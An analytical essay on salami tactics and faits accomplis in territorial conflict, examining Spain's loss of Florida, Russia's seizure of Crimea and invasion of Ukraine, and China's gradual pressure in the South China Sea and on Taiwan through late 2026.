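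Spain's negotiators had made a clear boundary their key demand because it promised to protect Mexico. In 1816 Madison had already instructed his minister in Madrid to offer to give up American claims west of the Sabine in exchange for East Florida. On Texas, Spain got much the same terms after Jackson's invasion as it could have had two years before it. The invasion seems to have hurried the settlement more than it changed the terms, at least on this point.

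Spain feared losing the rest of its empire more than losing Florida. Rebels had won major victories in Buenos Aires, New Granada, Venezuela and Chile in 1816 and 1817. In December 1818 Adams startled Onís by threatening to recognise the new republics. Spain begged for a guarantee against this, but Adams offered only verbal reassurances. Spain could still refuse to ratify the treaty, but once it ratified, it had no leverage left. The United States recognised the republics a year later.

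The boundary did not protect Spain's possessions for long either. After Mexico became independent, the United States hastily renegotiated the treaty with the new government, according to 64 Parishes. By 1825 Adams was instructing his minister in Mexico to ask for a border beyond the Sabine. Maass argues that Adams and Monroe had known in 1819 that their country would probably break the agreement eventually.

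### Maass's five conditions

Maass also states his rule for when a rival gives way as an inequality:

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

Here *r* is what Spain would lose by retaliating, *v* is the chance that retaliation would reverse the loss, *i* is the influence it has just lost, and *x* is what it expects to lose to later grabs. Suppose Florida is worth 10 to Spain, Spain fears losing another 30 afterwards, and it has a one-in-ten chance of getting Florida back. Retaliation can then be expected to save only 4, so Spain should give way if fighting would cost it more than that. If the chance were one in two, retaliation would save 20. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

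Three of Maass's five conditions are costly retaliation, difficult reversal and a rival with little fear of further grabs. Spain had just come through a civil war, and holding Florida would have taken more reinforcements than it could spare. A war would also have risked the colonies Spain still hoped to recover, and Adams's threat to recognize their independence increased that risk without the use of troops.

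American agents and armies left Spain with little authority to restore, which made the gains harder to reverse. In 1810, however, modest reinforcements could still make a difference. That December Vicente Folch, the governor of West Florida, offered to surrender Mobile and Pensacola because he expected to lose them to the rebels. The offer lapsed when Havana and Mexico sent help, and Mobile stayed Spanish for more than two years. By 1818 Spain had few reinforcements to send.

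American leaders tried to calm Spain's fear of further seizures by blaming private adventurers, appealing to self-defence and offering a firm boundary. Spain's leaders called American conduct "Machiavellian", so they may not have believed much of this. But the inequality suggests that their doubts hardly mattered by 1819. Spain's fear of future losses counts only in proportion to its chance of reversing the present one, and that chance was close to zero, so Spain would have signed the treaty even if it had expected the worst.

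Maass's formula assumes that retaliation prevents later losses only if it reverses the current one. But a state might retaliate without hope of recovering what it lost, to discourage the next seizure. Spain could hardly afford this, but a richer defender might.

The remaining two conditions explain why the Americans kept trying. Each gain took little effort, because the United States relied mostly on agents, rebels and frontier militias, and even Jackson's campaign met little resistance. Each also raised the prospect of more, with the rest of Florida in view from the start and Texas after that.

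### Limits of the evidence

Florida fits the model closely, but it is a weak test because Maass chose it for its fit. He says he left cases in which states did not use salami tactics for later studies. Florida can show how the five conditions might work together, but not how often a state in the same position takes everything, stops halfway or ends up in a war. The quantities in Maass's model are meant to describe the aggressor's own estimates, including its estimate of what its rival fears. Much of his evidence comes from American state papers and Adams's memoirs, which are better sources for why Washington expected Spain to give way than for why Spain did.

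Spain's collapse is a more serious problem. In Fearon's model, where a weaker state may accept its own elimination, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. American gains in Florida weakened Spain in this way to some extent, but Napoleon's invasion and the South American revolutions probably weakened it much more. Folch reportedly told Claiborne in 1809, before the first slice, that the Floridas would soon fall to the United States in the course of events. Claiborne was a keen annexationist, though, and may have read his own hopes into the remark. We cannot tell from this case whether small gains alone would have led a healthy empire to sign.

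### Answers to the three questions

The discrete step came when Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida on 22 February 1819, and the transfer took legal effect on the same day in 1821. Jackson's campaign was the most dramatic event of the decade, but it did not transfer sovereignty. Spain had to complete the last slice, even though it was the side losing Florida.

Spain saw the step in time because it had negotiated it, but could not effectively contest it. Ferdinand delayed signing for twenty months, but even a refusal would not have given him the troops to hold Florida. The point of no return probably came between the relief of West Florida after Folch's offer and Spain's proposal of January 1818, though no single event marks it. Britain also saw what was happening and could have intervened, but it had decided that Florida was not worth the trouble.

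Spain held out for compensation but did not reverse the loss, and most of what it got was soon worth little to it. Opposition to the seizure of Amelia Island in 1812 had been more effective. Britain's protest led Madison to disown his agent, and East Florida remained Spanish for the rest of the decade.

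## Russia in Crimea and Ukraine, 2014 to 2022

Russia took Crimea in 2014 without a treaty like the one in which Spain ceded Florida. It kept the peninsula and faced consequences it could tolerate. But holding Crimea did not give Russia the say it also wanted in whether Ukraine aligned with Moscow or the West, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### What Russia had before 2014

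Russia's Black Sea Fleet was already based at Sevastopol, under a lease that the Kharkiv Pact of 2010 extended to 2042 in return for cheaper gas. Russian forces were in Crimea lawfully under this lease, which was not a fait accompli because Kyiv had agreed to it. Moscow had also sponsored friendly politicians in neighbouring states and given Russian passports to sympathetic minorities there. *Salami Tactics* treats the politicians as a source of influence and the passports as a potential pretext, since Russia could later claim to be protecting its own citizens.

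Russia used that pretext in Georgia in 2008. Attacks by South Ossetian separatists goaded President Mikheil Saakashvili into an assault, and Russian troops then occupied South Ossetia and Abkhazia. President George W. Bush flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else. His defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that the United States had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and he saw no reason to change. After the war, the occupying troops sometimes moved their border fences forward at night.

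Vladimir Putin would probably have preferred to leave things in Ukraine as they were. President Viktor Yanukovych, in whom he had invested heavily, had turned down closer ties with the European Union. That decision set off the protests that brought Yanukovych down in February 2014, apparently to Putin's surprise. Maass thinks Putin then decided to salvage by force the parts of Ukraine he valued most. On this account, Russia seized land because it had just lost much of its influence over Ukraine's government, not as the first slice of a planned series.

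### Nineteen days in Crimea

On 27 February 2014 armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. They took airports and military bases, and set up checkpoints that cut the peninsula off from the mainland. The new authorities held a referendum on 16 March, and on 18 March Putin signed a treaty annexing Crimea. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and almost its entire navy, and counts one Ukrainian casualty.

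The soldiers were in plain view, but Putin said they were local self-defence groups who might have got their Russian-looking uniforms from shops. He admitted only later that Russian servicemen had backed them. Few governments can have believed him, but the story could still help Russia, because anyone who wanted to punish it first had to establish that it was responsible. This also gave a respectable reason to those who preferred to wait. The United States and the European Union published their first lists of sanctioned officials on 17 March, eighteen days after the seizure of the parliament and one day before the annexation. The disguise probably explains only part of this delay, because the European Union needed 28 governments to agree and would have been slow anyway.

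The disguise mattered less in Kyiv. The interim government was a few days old and had no American military support. It told its forces in Crimea not to resist, partly because it feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia an excuse for a wider intervention, a reasonable fear after the war in Georgia. Colas, however, reports Dan Altman's finding that a land grab often fails if the defender responds with vigorous military force while it is still under way. Such a response might have worked in Crimea in the first hours, but Russian troops were already on the peninsula and the government would have been risking the rest of the country.

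The discrete step clearly came at the end of February, not on 18 March. By the time of the referendum, Russia controlled the roads, the airports and the parliament. The referendum gave voters no option to keep the status quo. Officials reported 97 percent in favour on a turnout of 83 percent, but Maass cites figures that Putin's own Human Rights Council accidentally disclosed, with 50 to 60 percent in favour on a turnout of 30 percent. If these are right, only 15 to 18 percent of the electorate voted to join Russia. The referendum and the 18 March ceremony looked like the moments of decision, but by then it was too late to contest the seizure easily.

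### A response that reversed nothing

Crimea is sometimes cited as a visible seizure that provoked the response earlier gains had avoided, and it did provoke a response. On 24 March 2014 the other members of the G8, a group of large industrial democracies and Russia, suspended Russia indefinitely. American and European sanctions grew in stages through the spring and summer. By the end of 2015 the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, estimated that sanctions had cost his country more than $100 billion. In July 2016 NATO decided to send battalions to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland.

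None of this got Crimea back, and most of it was never likely to. President Barack Obama ruled out force, saying, "We don't need a war". The NATO battalions went to countries that Russia had not attacked, more than two years after the annexation. They may have made a similar seizure in the Baltic states less attractive, which would benefit Estonia and its neighbours more than Ukraine.

Medvedev's figure also overstates what Crimea alone cost Russia. In April 2014 armed groups seized government buildings in Donetsk and Luhansk, the two regions that make up the Donbas. Putin again denied that Russian units were there, even as captured soldiers admitted they were Russian paratroopers. The heaviest sanctions, on banks, energy and arms, came at the end of July, after a missile fired from separatist territory had destroyed a Malaysian airliner carrying 298 people. Much of the $100 billion was therefore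 a penalty for the war in the Donbas. Falling oil prices were also hurting Russia's economy, which makes any estimate of the sanctions' effect uncertain.

Putin probably expected some retaliation. In Maass's model, a state will go ahead even when it expects retaliation, as long as it thinks the gain outweighs the likely punishment and the rival is unlikely to reverse the gain. Taking Crimea secured the naval base, and the fighting that followed stalled Ukraine's progress towards NATO. The annexation was also popular at home, where Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points to over 80 percent. He may have misjudged how much the punishment would hurt, since oil still cost about $100 a barrel in August 2014 and he had no reason to foresee the slump. He tried to limit further sanctions by banning European farm products and reminding Europe that it relied on Russian gas.

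### Crimea among other land grabs

Altman, a political scientist who has collected data on conquest since the First World War, compares Russia's seizure of Crimea to a robbery in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018). An armed robber can shoot a man and take his wallet, which corresponds to Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990. He can threaten to shoot until the man hands it over, which corresponds to Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man won't fight to get it back, which corresponds to Russia's seizure of Crimea. Russia could have demanded Crimea and threatened war, but it took the territory without doing so.

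The third method is the usual one. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counts 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 publicly declared threats that led another state to cede territory. These counts include only gains, so they do not show which method succeeds more often. They also leave out private and unspoken threats.

How often a land grab leads to war seems to depend on what the state seizes. Altman finds 36 seizures of islands since 1918, only one of which led to war, over the Falklands. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. But islands are often empty, and seizing territory elsewhere can go badly wrong. By 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice, the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999, both times over small pieces of territory. Altman thinks a miscalculated fait accompli is probably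 the most likely way for a war with Russia or China to start.

Crimea looks atypical. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman finds that states increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison, because taking these is less likely to start a war. Crimea had two million people and several Ukrainian bases, and according to The Economist it was the first large conquest since the late 1970s. Yet Russia took it with little violence in February 2014, when Ukraine barely had a government. This suggests that the size of a slice matters less than whether the defender is able to fight for it.

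Altman's newer dataset covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, describes a change in method. Before 1945 a state bent on conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, whereas today it more often seizes a small area and then tries to avoid a war. Miscalculated grabs have nevertheless started many of the wars since 1945. The longer period also takes in the invasion of 2022, in which Russia went back to the older method. (The 175 include failures, so one cannot subtract the earlier 112 to see what is new. Colas, also drawing on Altman, gives yet another count for the years since 1945: 65 faits accomplis and four attempts to absorb a whole state by force.)

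These numbers do not show whether small gains can deliver a whole country, because Altman reserves the term fait accompli for limited gains and classes attempts on entire states as brute force. The counts also do not show whether a series of separate seizures ever led to control of a government. Many seizures were probably not meant to be part of such a series. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that the value of the land rarely explains seizures since 1945, and that actors more often take territory "to be seen seizing it", often because of military officers' career incentives.

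### Land without allegiance

Russia's larger aim began to fail almost at once. On 21 March 2014, three days after the annexation, the new Ukrainian government signed the political part of the EU agreement that Yanukovych had refused, and it signed the trade part in June. In 2019 Ukraine wrote the goal of joining the EU and NATO into its constitution.

Milevski blames the seizures for part of this. By taking Crimea and part of the Donbas, Russia removed its strongest areas of support from Ukrainian politics. If 100 voters were evenly split between a candidate who favours Moscow and one who favours the West, removing a region of 12 voters, nine of whom favour Moscow, would put the western candidate ahead by 47 to 41 without anyone changing their mind. These numbers are only an illustration, but Yanukovych had won the presidency in 2010 by less than four percentage points. The annexation surely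 changed minds as well, because it was harder to campaign for friendship with Russia after it had taken Ukrainian territory.

A campaign of small gains can move whoever runs it further from the last slice if the gains count in one contest and the prize lies in another. The bargaining models assume that both belong to the same contest. In Fearon's model, every piece of land makes the next one easier to take because land brings military strength. Crimea did bring Russia military strength, and Russian troops used it as a base for invading southern Ukraine in 2022. But taking Crimea also lost Russia votes in the contest over who would govern in Kyiv.

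Russia did not win Ukraine's allegiance, but it could probably obstruct Ukraine's entry into NATO. Maass thought in 2021 that the annexation of Crimea and the war in the Donbas had halted Ukraine's progress towards membership, as the 2008 war had halted Georgia's. An alliance is reluctant to admit a country that is already fighting Russia on its own territory.

Russia also tried to turn the land into influence. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 provided for the separatist areas to return to Ukraine with a special status. On Moscow's reading, this would have given its clients a lasting hold on national policy, so successive governments in Kyiv resisted that reading. If they had accepted it, Russia might have gained a good deal of control over Ukraine's direction through a constitutional amendment, without an invasion. This possibility counts somewhat against Milevski's view that a country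 can only choose between east and west in a single moment, although it depended on Kyiv's consent.

### Why Putin invaded

On 24 February 2022 Russia attacked from several directions at once and sent a column towards Kyiv. Accounts of why it did so differ, and only some imply that gradual pressure had achieved all it could.

Milevski's own explanation is that Putin ran out of patience and perhaps saw his chances of changing Ukraine's course shrinking every year. If delay favoured the West, he had to act before success became impossible. This is the logic of preventive war, with Russia as the declining side. It explains the timing well, and it best supports the idea of a necessary last slice, since on this account Russia invaded because everything milder had failed. But Milevski infers Putin's reasoning from what Putin did, and qualifies it with "perhaps" and "presumably".

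A second account gives more weight to what Putin wanted than to how much time he had. In July 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians had always been one people. Colas finds the essay's logic impossible to follow, but thinks such historical claims deserve attention because they signal how much a leader cares about a territory. If Putin had come to want Ukraine more, he might have invaded even if gradual methods were still available.

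Moscow presents the conflict as a response to NATO. According to Soha's *Nga*, a Vietnamese summary of agency reports from late 2026, Russia still insists that any peace must deal with what it calls the root causes of the conflict, including the alliance's expansion and Ukraine's wish to join. Putin made a similar argument in 2014, when he warned that NATO's navy might end up in Sevastopol. That argument does not easily explain the 2022 invasion, because by then Russia had Sevastopol and Ukraine was no closer to being admitted. It works better if Russia was worried about Western weapons and training reaching Ukraine without membership, which its hold on the Donbas did not stop.

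Putin may also have thought it would be easy. Crimea had fallen in days, the West had never used force, and he had survived the sanctions. The thrust at Kyiv makes most sense as an attempt to repeat Crimea on a much larger scale, by replacing the government before anyone could organise a response. This explanation is compatible with all the others, which concern why he wanted to act rather than why he expected to succeed. If this explanation is correct, his earlier success led him to underestimate the size of the last slice.

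The public record does not settle the matter. Maass remarked that much of Putin's planning in 2014 is unknown outside his inner circle, and the same is true of 2022. The most plausible explanation seems to combine a closing window with an expectation of quick victory.

### A larger response, and a partial reversal

Ukraine and its supporters saw this step coming, and American officials had warned publicly of an invasion for months. Ukraine and its supporters failed to deter it, but this time Ukraine fought, and its supporters did far more than in 2014. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and supplied weapons on a large scale. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, though both had stayed out throughout the Cold War.

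Even so, no NATO government sent its army to fight. Western governments increased their military aid gradually, and Colas observed in June 2022 that they had crossed many of Russia's declared red lines without Russia reacting. They too were taking small steps, each too minor for Russia to risk a war with NATO over, and Russia was now the side that would have to escalate to stop them.

The response stopped Russia from overthrowing the government but left it holding much of the land. According to New York Post's *Nearly four years into war Russia has gained little*, Ukraine cut the occupied share of the country to just over 20 percent by driving Russian forces back from Kyiv by April 2022, and then to nearly 18 percent with counteroffensives that autumn. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* estimates that Russia has seized about 75,000 square kilometres since the invasion and holds about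 120,000 in all, roughly a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea and the other areas it took before 2022. The loss of life has been far greater than in 2014. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* gives at least 16,000 civilian deaths and at least 280,000 Russian servicemen lost.

Since then Russia has gone back to taking small pieces of territory, now in open war and with heavy losses. It seized about 4,600 square kilometres in 2025, according to Hvylya's *Russia seized 1,780 square miles in 2025 and is still losing strategically*, which takes its figures from an article by the military analyst Michael Kofman. At that rate, Russia would need roughly a century to occupy the rest of Ukraine. Kofman suggests that the slow pace is why Putin wants Ukraine to hand territory over. The advance stalled in 2026, and LBC reports that Russia's spring offensive failed and a Ukrainian counteroffensive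 recovered some ground.

As of early December 2026, Russia was still seeking by treaty what it had not managed to take. Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*, a Ukrainian survey of press reports on the talks, says the Kremlin is demanding the whole of the Donbas and the withdrawal of NATO forces to the lines of 1997. It also cites a Financial Times report that the United States wants a deal by early January, though President Trump denied having set a deadline. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, has said he is ready for a ceasefire along the current front. That would leave Russia with the land it holds, and Ukraine would have to be the one to escalate if it ever wanted that land back, but it would give Russia no say in how Ukraine governs itself.

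Ukraine is much better placed to refuse than Spain was in 1819, since it has a large army and the support of most of Europe. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, with no date set for the next round. On 3 December, the American secretary of state privately told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about negotiating, according to *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (Hyatt, 2026).

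## China in the South China Sea and toward Taiwan

Russia took land from Ukraine but could not win its allegiance by the same means. China is seeking both territory and allegiance. It wants to control reefs and the surrounding waters in the South China Sea, and to govern Taiwan, whose 23 million people elect their own president. It presses both claims with coast guard patrols, military exercises and declarations of legal authority. China has steadily expanded its control at sea for more than a decade without a war, but Taiwan's government still refuses rule from Beijing.

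### Scarborough Shoal and the artificial islands

Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reef around a lagoon, lies inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the band of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state has the rights to fish and minerals. In 2012 Chinese and Philippine vessels faced each other there until the Philippine forces withdrew. China has effectively controlled the shoal ever since, according to The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026), and its coast guard decides how far Filipino fishermen can go. An arbitral tribunal in The Hague ruled against China's claims in 2016, but China disregarded the ruling. The shoal therefore changed hands in a discrete step taken by the losing side, as Florida did when Spain gave it up, and China's gradual moves there came afterwards.

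Elsewhere, China built more than 3,200 acres of land between 2013 and 2016 by piling dredged sand onto reefs, according to DredgeWire's *China is dumping tons of sand in the South China Sea*. President Xi Jinping promised not to militarise the new islands. The National Interest's *Five Shades of Chinese Gray-Zone Strategy* argues that this promise delayed any serious American response until the airfields were under construction. China took longer to build up Mischief Reef, which it occupied in the mid-1990s. It described the first structures there as shelters for fishermen, turned them into a military outpost in 1998, and had added an airstrip and defensive weapons by 2016.

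The dredgers work on reefs that China already holds, so a rival who wants to stop them has to remove an outpost it has tolerated for years. No rival has tried. Vietnam protested in March 2026 about Antelope Reef, where China began dredging in October 2025 and soon had built about 1,490 acres. But Vietnam has also been building islands. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington project that monitors these waters by satellite, estimates in *Keeping Score* that Vietnam has built about 2,771 acres and China about 5,460. Vietnam's islands don't reverse China's gains, but they make Vietnam harder to push out.

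China has held Scarborough Shoal for fourteen years without building an island there. The National Interest suggests two reasons. The shoal is close to Luzon, the main Philippine island, and a fortress there might draw in the United States, which has a treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. Beijing also didn't want to alienate Rodrigo Duterte, then the Philippine president, who was seeking closer ties with China. Duterte left office in 2022 and relations have worsened sharply since, yet China still hasn't built there, so the treaty looks like the better explanation.

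China has increased its presence at Scarborough Shoal. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, uses ship-tracking data to count ship-days (one ship present for one day). China's coast guard had 516 ship-days there in 2024, 1,099 in 2025, and 933 in the first half of 2026. It averaged about five ships a day in the first half of 2026, compared with one or two from the Philippine coast guard and fisheries bureau. The Chinese ships often patrol a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, and six to eight militia boats stay closer in.

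In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal, and it has since installed buoys and antennas. In May 2026 a floating platform six metres square appeared in the lagoon. Manila protested, China called the platform a temporary research facility, and it was gone by 17 June. The protest may have prompted its removal, or the research may have ended. Sato points out that China has done all this without building a permanent structure or reclaiming land, which are the traditional red lines.

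Growth like this is easy to get used to. In January 2026 the Philippine navy counted 41 Chinese vessels at four disputed features. Its spokesman told reporters that these were "still within the normal numbers that we track", though he expected the numbers to rise (BusinessWorld, 2026). Over the next six months, the Chinese coast guard's monthly presence at Scarborough was 73 percent higher than a year earlier.

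### The grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal

The Philippines has also created a fait accompli in these waters. In 1999 its navy deliberately ran an old landing ship, the BRP *Sierra Madre*, onto Second Thomas Shoal, and it has kept a small crew aboard ever since. China would have to board or fire on a Philippine warship to remove the outpost, so here China is the side that must escalate to change the status quo.

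China has targeted the supplies instead. China and the Philippines reached a provisional arrangement on deliveries in 2024, which the Philippine foreign ministry credits with preventing confrontations, according to Corrales (2026), in *Philippines accuses China of obstructing resupply mission in South China Sea*. Beijing says the arrangement requires its permission for each delivery, but Manila says no permission is needed.

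On 24 September 2026 Chinese ships stopped a Philippine supply boat about 60 nautical miles from Second Thomas Shoal, and it turned back. Manila said that a Chinese coast guard vessel had risked a collision by manoeuvring dangerously, after a Chinese warship had warned of "compulsory measures", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Standoff Between China and Philippines Near Second Thomas Shoal*. *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions only tracking and verbal warnings. The American ambassador condemned China three days later but did not mention any military measures, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026).

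A delivery on 21 October got through. Fan and Shen (2026) claim in *Philippines denies needing China's approval for resupply*, published in the same Chinese newspaper, that the delivery crew first answered the coast guard's questions about every item aboard, including its weight. The Philippine armed forces denied seeking anyone's approval. Two deliveries are too few to establish who is right, and the newspaper is hardly neutral. But if its account is accurate, China has found a way to act gradually where only a single step seemed possible. The crew living on the ship can only stay or leave, but China can restrict their supplies in very small amounts.

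### How finely control of the sea can be cut

Control of water consists of small, separate matters, such as who fishes in a lagoon this week and whose patrol turns back, and none of them changes sharply when China adds another cutter. The sea is therefore close to the finely divisible territory in Fearon's model and, unsurprisingly, the responses have stayed small too. The Philippines has protested, run its own patrols and held joint exercises with the United States.

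Unlike control of an island, control of water also lapses when the ships leave. China has to renew its hold on Scarborough Shoal every day, and even at the present level of effort that hold is incomplete. Daily Tribune's *Gov't delivers fuel assistance to Filipino fishermen at Bajo de Masinloc* (2026), which uses a Philippine name for the shoal, reports that 40 to 50 Filipino boats fishing nearby lined up for fuel from a government vessel on 27 October 2026. China later announced that its forces had carried out combat-readiness patrols there on 29 November, but the Philippine armed forces said they had been watching and had seen no such patrols, according to Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026). An artificial island would make China's hold much more permanent, but China has avoided the step of building one.

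China may not need to complete its control of the South China Sea. It has probably had decisive control of its large islands since about 2016, and arguably of Scarborough Shoal since 2012. It does not have exclusive control, and some of that looks out of reach without an open clash. It cannot take the outposts that the Philippines and Vietnam occupy without using force against the people on them, unless it can cut off their supplies until they leave. The *Sierra Madre*, a grounded ship that serves as a Philippine outpost, dates from the 1940s, so China might only have to block repair materials for long enough. China also cannot gradually keep American ships out, because shadowing them does not make them leave. Chinese vessels shadowed American and Philippine ships exercising near Scarborough in June 2026 (Zhang 2026, *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed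 shoal*).

China has gained a great deal at sea through gradual steps, and its rivals saw nearly all of them happen. They had the ships to contest a hut on a reef or a handful of dredgers, but did not think any one of these was worth a war.

### Pressure on Taiwan in 2025 and 2026

Chinese military aircraft flew 5,709 sorties around Taiwan in 2025, according to a report by the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) that The Defense Post summarises. The report gives 380 for 2020, but the fifteenfold rise is probably exaggerated. The early figures appear to count only entries into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a buffer outside its sovereign airspace, while the later ones appear to count all flights nearby. The Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 3,764 entries into the zone in 2025, up 22.4 percent from 2024.

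From January to September 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense recorded 3,003 sorties by Chinese aircraft that crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait or entered nearby airspace, and 2,000 sorties by Chinese naval vessels (*Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness*, 2025).

China began its Justice Mission 2025 war games on 29 December 2025, eleven days after Washington announced $11.1 billion of arms sales to Taiwan. They were the sixth major round since 2022. China marked out five zones around the island and practised sealing off the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung, according to Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy* (2025). Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 200 aircraft, nearly 30 navy and coast guard ships and 27 rockets.

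Chinese flights near Taiwan then fell by half in 2026. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counts 2,264 sorties in the first ten months of the year, against 4,569 in the same period of 2025, with fewer in every month than a year earlier. On 3 November, 49 aircraft flew, the most in a single day so far that year. Activity at sea increased. Taiwan detected at most 46 Chinese official ships a month from January to May, but 165 in October. By the end of October, its coast guard had recorded 66 incursions by Chinese government vessels.

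The number of flights shouldn't have halved if each one added to China's gains, which suggests that most were never slices. When a bomber turns back, Taiwan has lost nothing that it must fight to recover. China's lasting gain is more likely to be a cut in Taiwan's warning time. Both sides used to respect the median line, but Chinese aircraft crossed it on 16 days in October, and Taiwan's defence ministry complains that such flights leave it less time to react. If China ever turned an exercise into an attack, which Taiwan's forces train for, the first hours might look much like a normal day.

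The coast guard patrols look more like slices. In June 2026 China began what it called a law enforcement operation in the waters east of Taiwan, where its coast guard had previously appeared only during blockade-style exercises. The coast guard radioed three passing cargo ships to ask about their crews and destinations, and a Singapore-flagged container ship answered, according to ARY News' *China signals 'new normal' with coast guard patrols off Taiwan's east* (2026). Successive formations have since replaced the first. *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback* (Jackson and Blanchard, 2026) reports that in July Taiwan told its own ships there to ignore any demand to board them and said its coast guard would step in if necessary. A boarding would make a good tripwire, since both sides would know it had happened. But the instruction covered Taiwanese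 ships, so a foreign captain who lets the Chinese aboard would not set it off.

### Why Taiwan seems to need an event

Soldiers, police and tax collectors in Taiwan take their orders from a government in Taipei. China can take some of the fish in a lagoon and leave the rest, but it is hard to see how it could divide these people's obedience in the same way, so control over them looks like the kind of indivisible prize Milevski has in mind.

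Some parts of the problem can be split into smaller steps. China could seize the Pratas Islands, which are more than 400 kilometres from Taiwan and have no permanent civilian population. Taiwan says it expelled Chinese coast guard ships from the waters around them 13 times by the end of October. Taking the Pratas would be the ordinary kind of land grab that Altman counts. It would leave the government in Taipei in place and, judging by Crimea, might well turn voters further against Beijing.

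Analysts mostly discuss four ways in which China might gain control of the whole island of Taiwan. One is a negotiated capitulation, in which Taiwan's leaders would agree to some form of rule from Beijing. The signing would be public even if the talks were secret. Taiwan's voters, legislators and soldiers could contest it, but foreign governments would find it hard to justify going to war for a government that had just surrendered.

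In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would decide which ships could reach Taiwan and would present this as policing. Other countries would see the quarantine but might not be able to say when it began. Diaz, in *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, observes that gray-zone crises rarely begin at a distinct moment and that governments tend to declare them in retrospect. He is writing about attacks whose author is hidden, and he expressly excludes the Chinese coast guard. But the start of a quarantine could also be unclear if the coast guard moved gradually from radio calls to inspections and from a few ships to most of them. Su Tzu-yun, a military analyst in Taipei, says that the radio calls east of the island are effectively a rehearsal for a quarantine or a blockade. Others could contest a quarantine one ship at a time, by refusing inspection or providing escorts, but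 each time they would have to decide whether the cargo was worth a collision.

A blockade would close Taiwan's ports by military force. Governments generally treat that as an act of war, so there would be little doubt that a crisis had begun. In August 2026, Taiwan's navy and coast guard prepared for a blockade by holding their first joint drill in escorting a merchant ship to the island's eastern ports (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan Navy, Coast Guard hold first joint anti-blockade drill*, 2026). To break a blockade, however, Taiwan or its partners would have to sail at the Chinese ships and risk firing first, so they would have to decide whether to escalate a crisis that China had started.

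An invasion would be the easiest of the four to see coming, because China would have to gather troops and ships on a scale that would be hard to hide from satellites, though frequent exercises could obscure the final preparations. Taiwan would resist, and the United States and Japan might join in. An invasion is also the only one of the four that could give China control without anyone signing an agreement.

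A quarantine or blockade would not by itself give China control of Taiwan. It could only make Taiwan's leaders more willing to sign an agreement on China's terms, so if it worked, the last slice would still be a capitulation. That capitulation might come long after the point of no return, when Taiwan had too little food or fuel left for a refusal to matter.

### Could Taiwan give in without a war?

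China has not gained control of Taiwan, given up, or attempted an invasion, so it is too early to tell from this case whether gradual pressure is enough or an open act is needed. The evidence can only help estimate how likely Taiwan currently is to capitulate.

The Taiwanese might accept unification without wanting it if they concluded that resistance was hopeless and that nobody would help. Beijing seems to think it worth trying to convince them of this. Taiwan News reports that, according to Taiwan's defence ministry, during the December exercise China spread messages meant to cast doubt on American support and promote surrender. Domino Theory cites Brookings Institution surveys from July 2024 and early 2025 which found that Donald Trump's election and first months in office had already seriously damaged Taiwanese faith in the United States.

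Taiwan's party politics could also move gradually towards Beijing. In 2025 the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, chose as its chairwoman Cheng Li-wun, who has long promoted a Chinese national identity. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) notes that agreement with "one China" rose markedly among the party's supporters at about that time, and expresses concern that an opposition leader can now voice such views without a ruinous backlash. A friendlier government might open political talks and spend less on defence. Voters could undo each of these steps at first, though perhaps not after China's military advantage had grown. China would then be dealing with a more receptive government before it had made any demand.

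Public opinion in Taiwan is far from accepting rule by Beijing. Focus Taiwan's *70% in Taiwan view Chinese coast guard patrols as 'ill will'* (2026) reports an August 2026 poll in which 81.2 percent opposed "one country, two systems", Beijing's formula for ruling Taiwan as a special region, and 83.6 percent favoured broadly keeping the status quo. The patrols don't seem to be winning people over either, since 70.5 percent called them an act of ill will. The government commissioned the poll, but a university research centre did the interviews, and answers to the long-running questions have barely changed over the years. One question asked about rejecting unification "with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. That wording encourages people to reject unification, yet only 68.9 percent agreed with the statement. In a separate survey series, support for political talks with Beijing fell to a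 record low of 61.6 percent in 2026.

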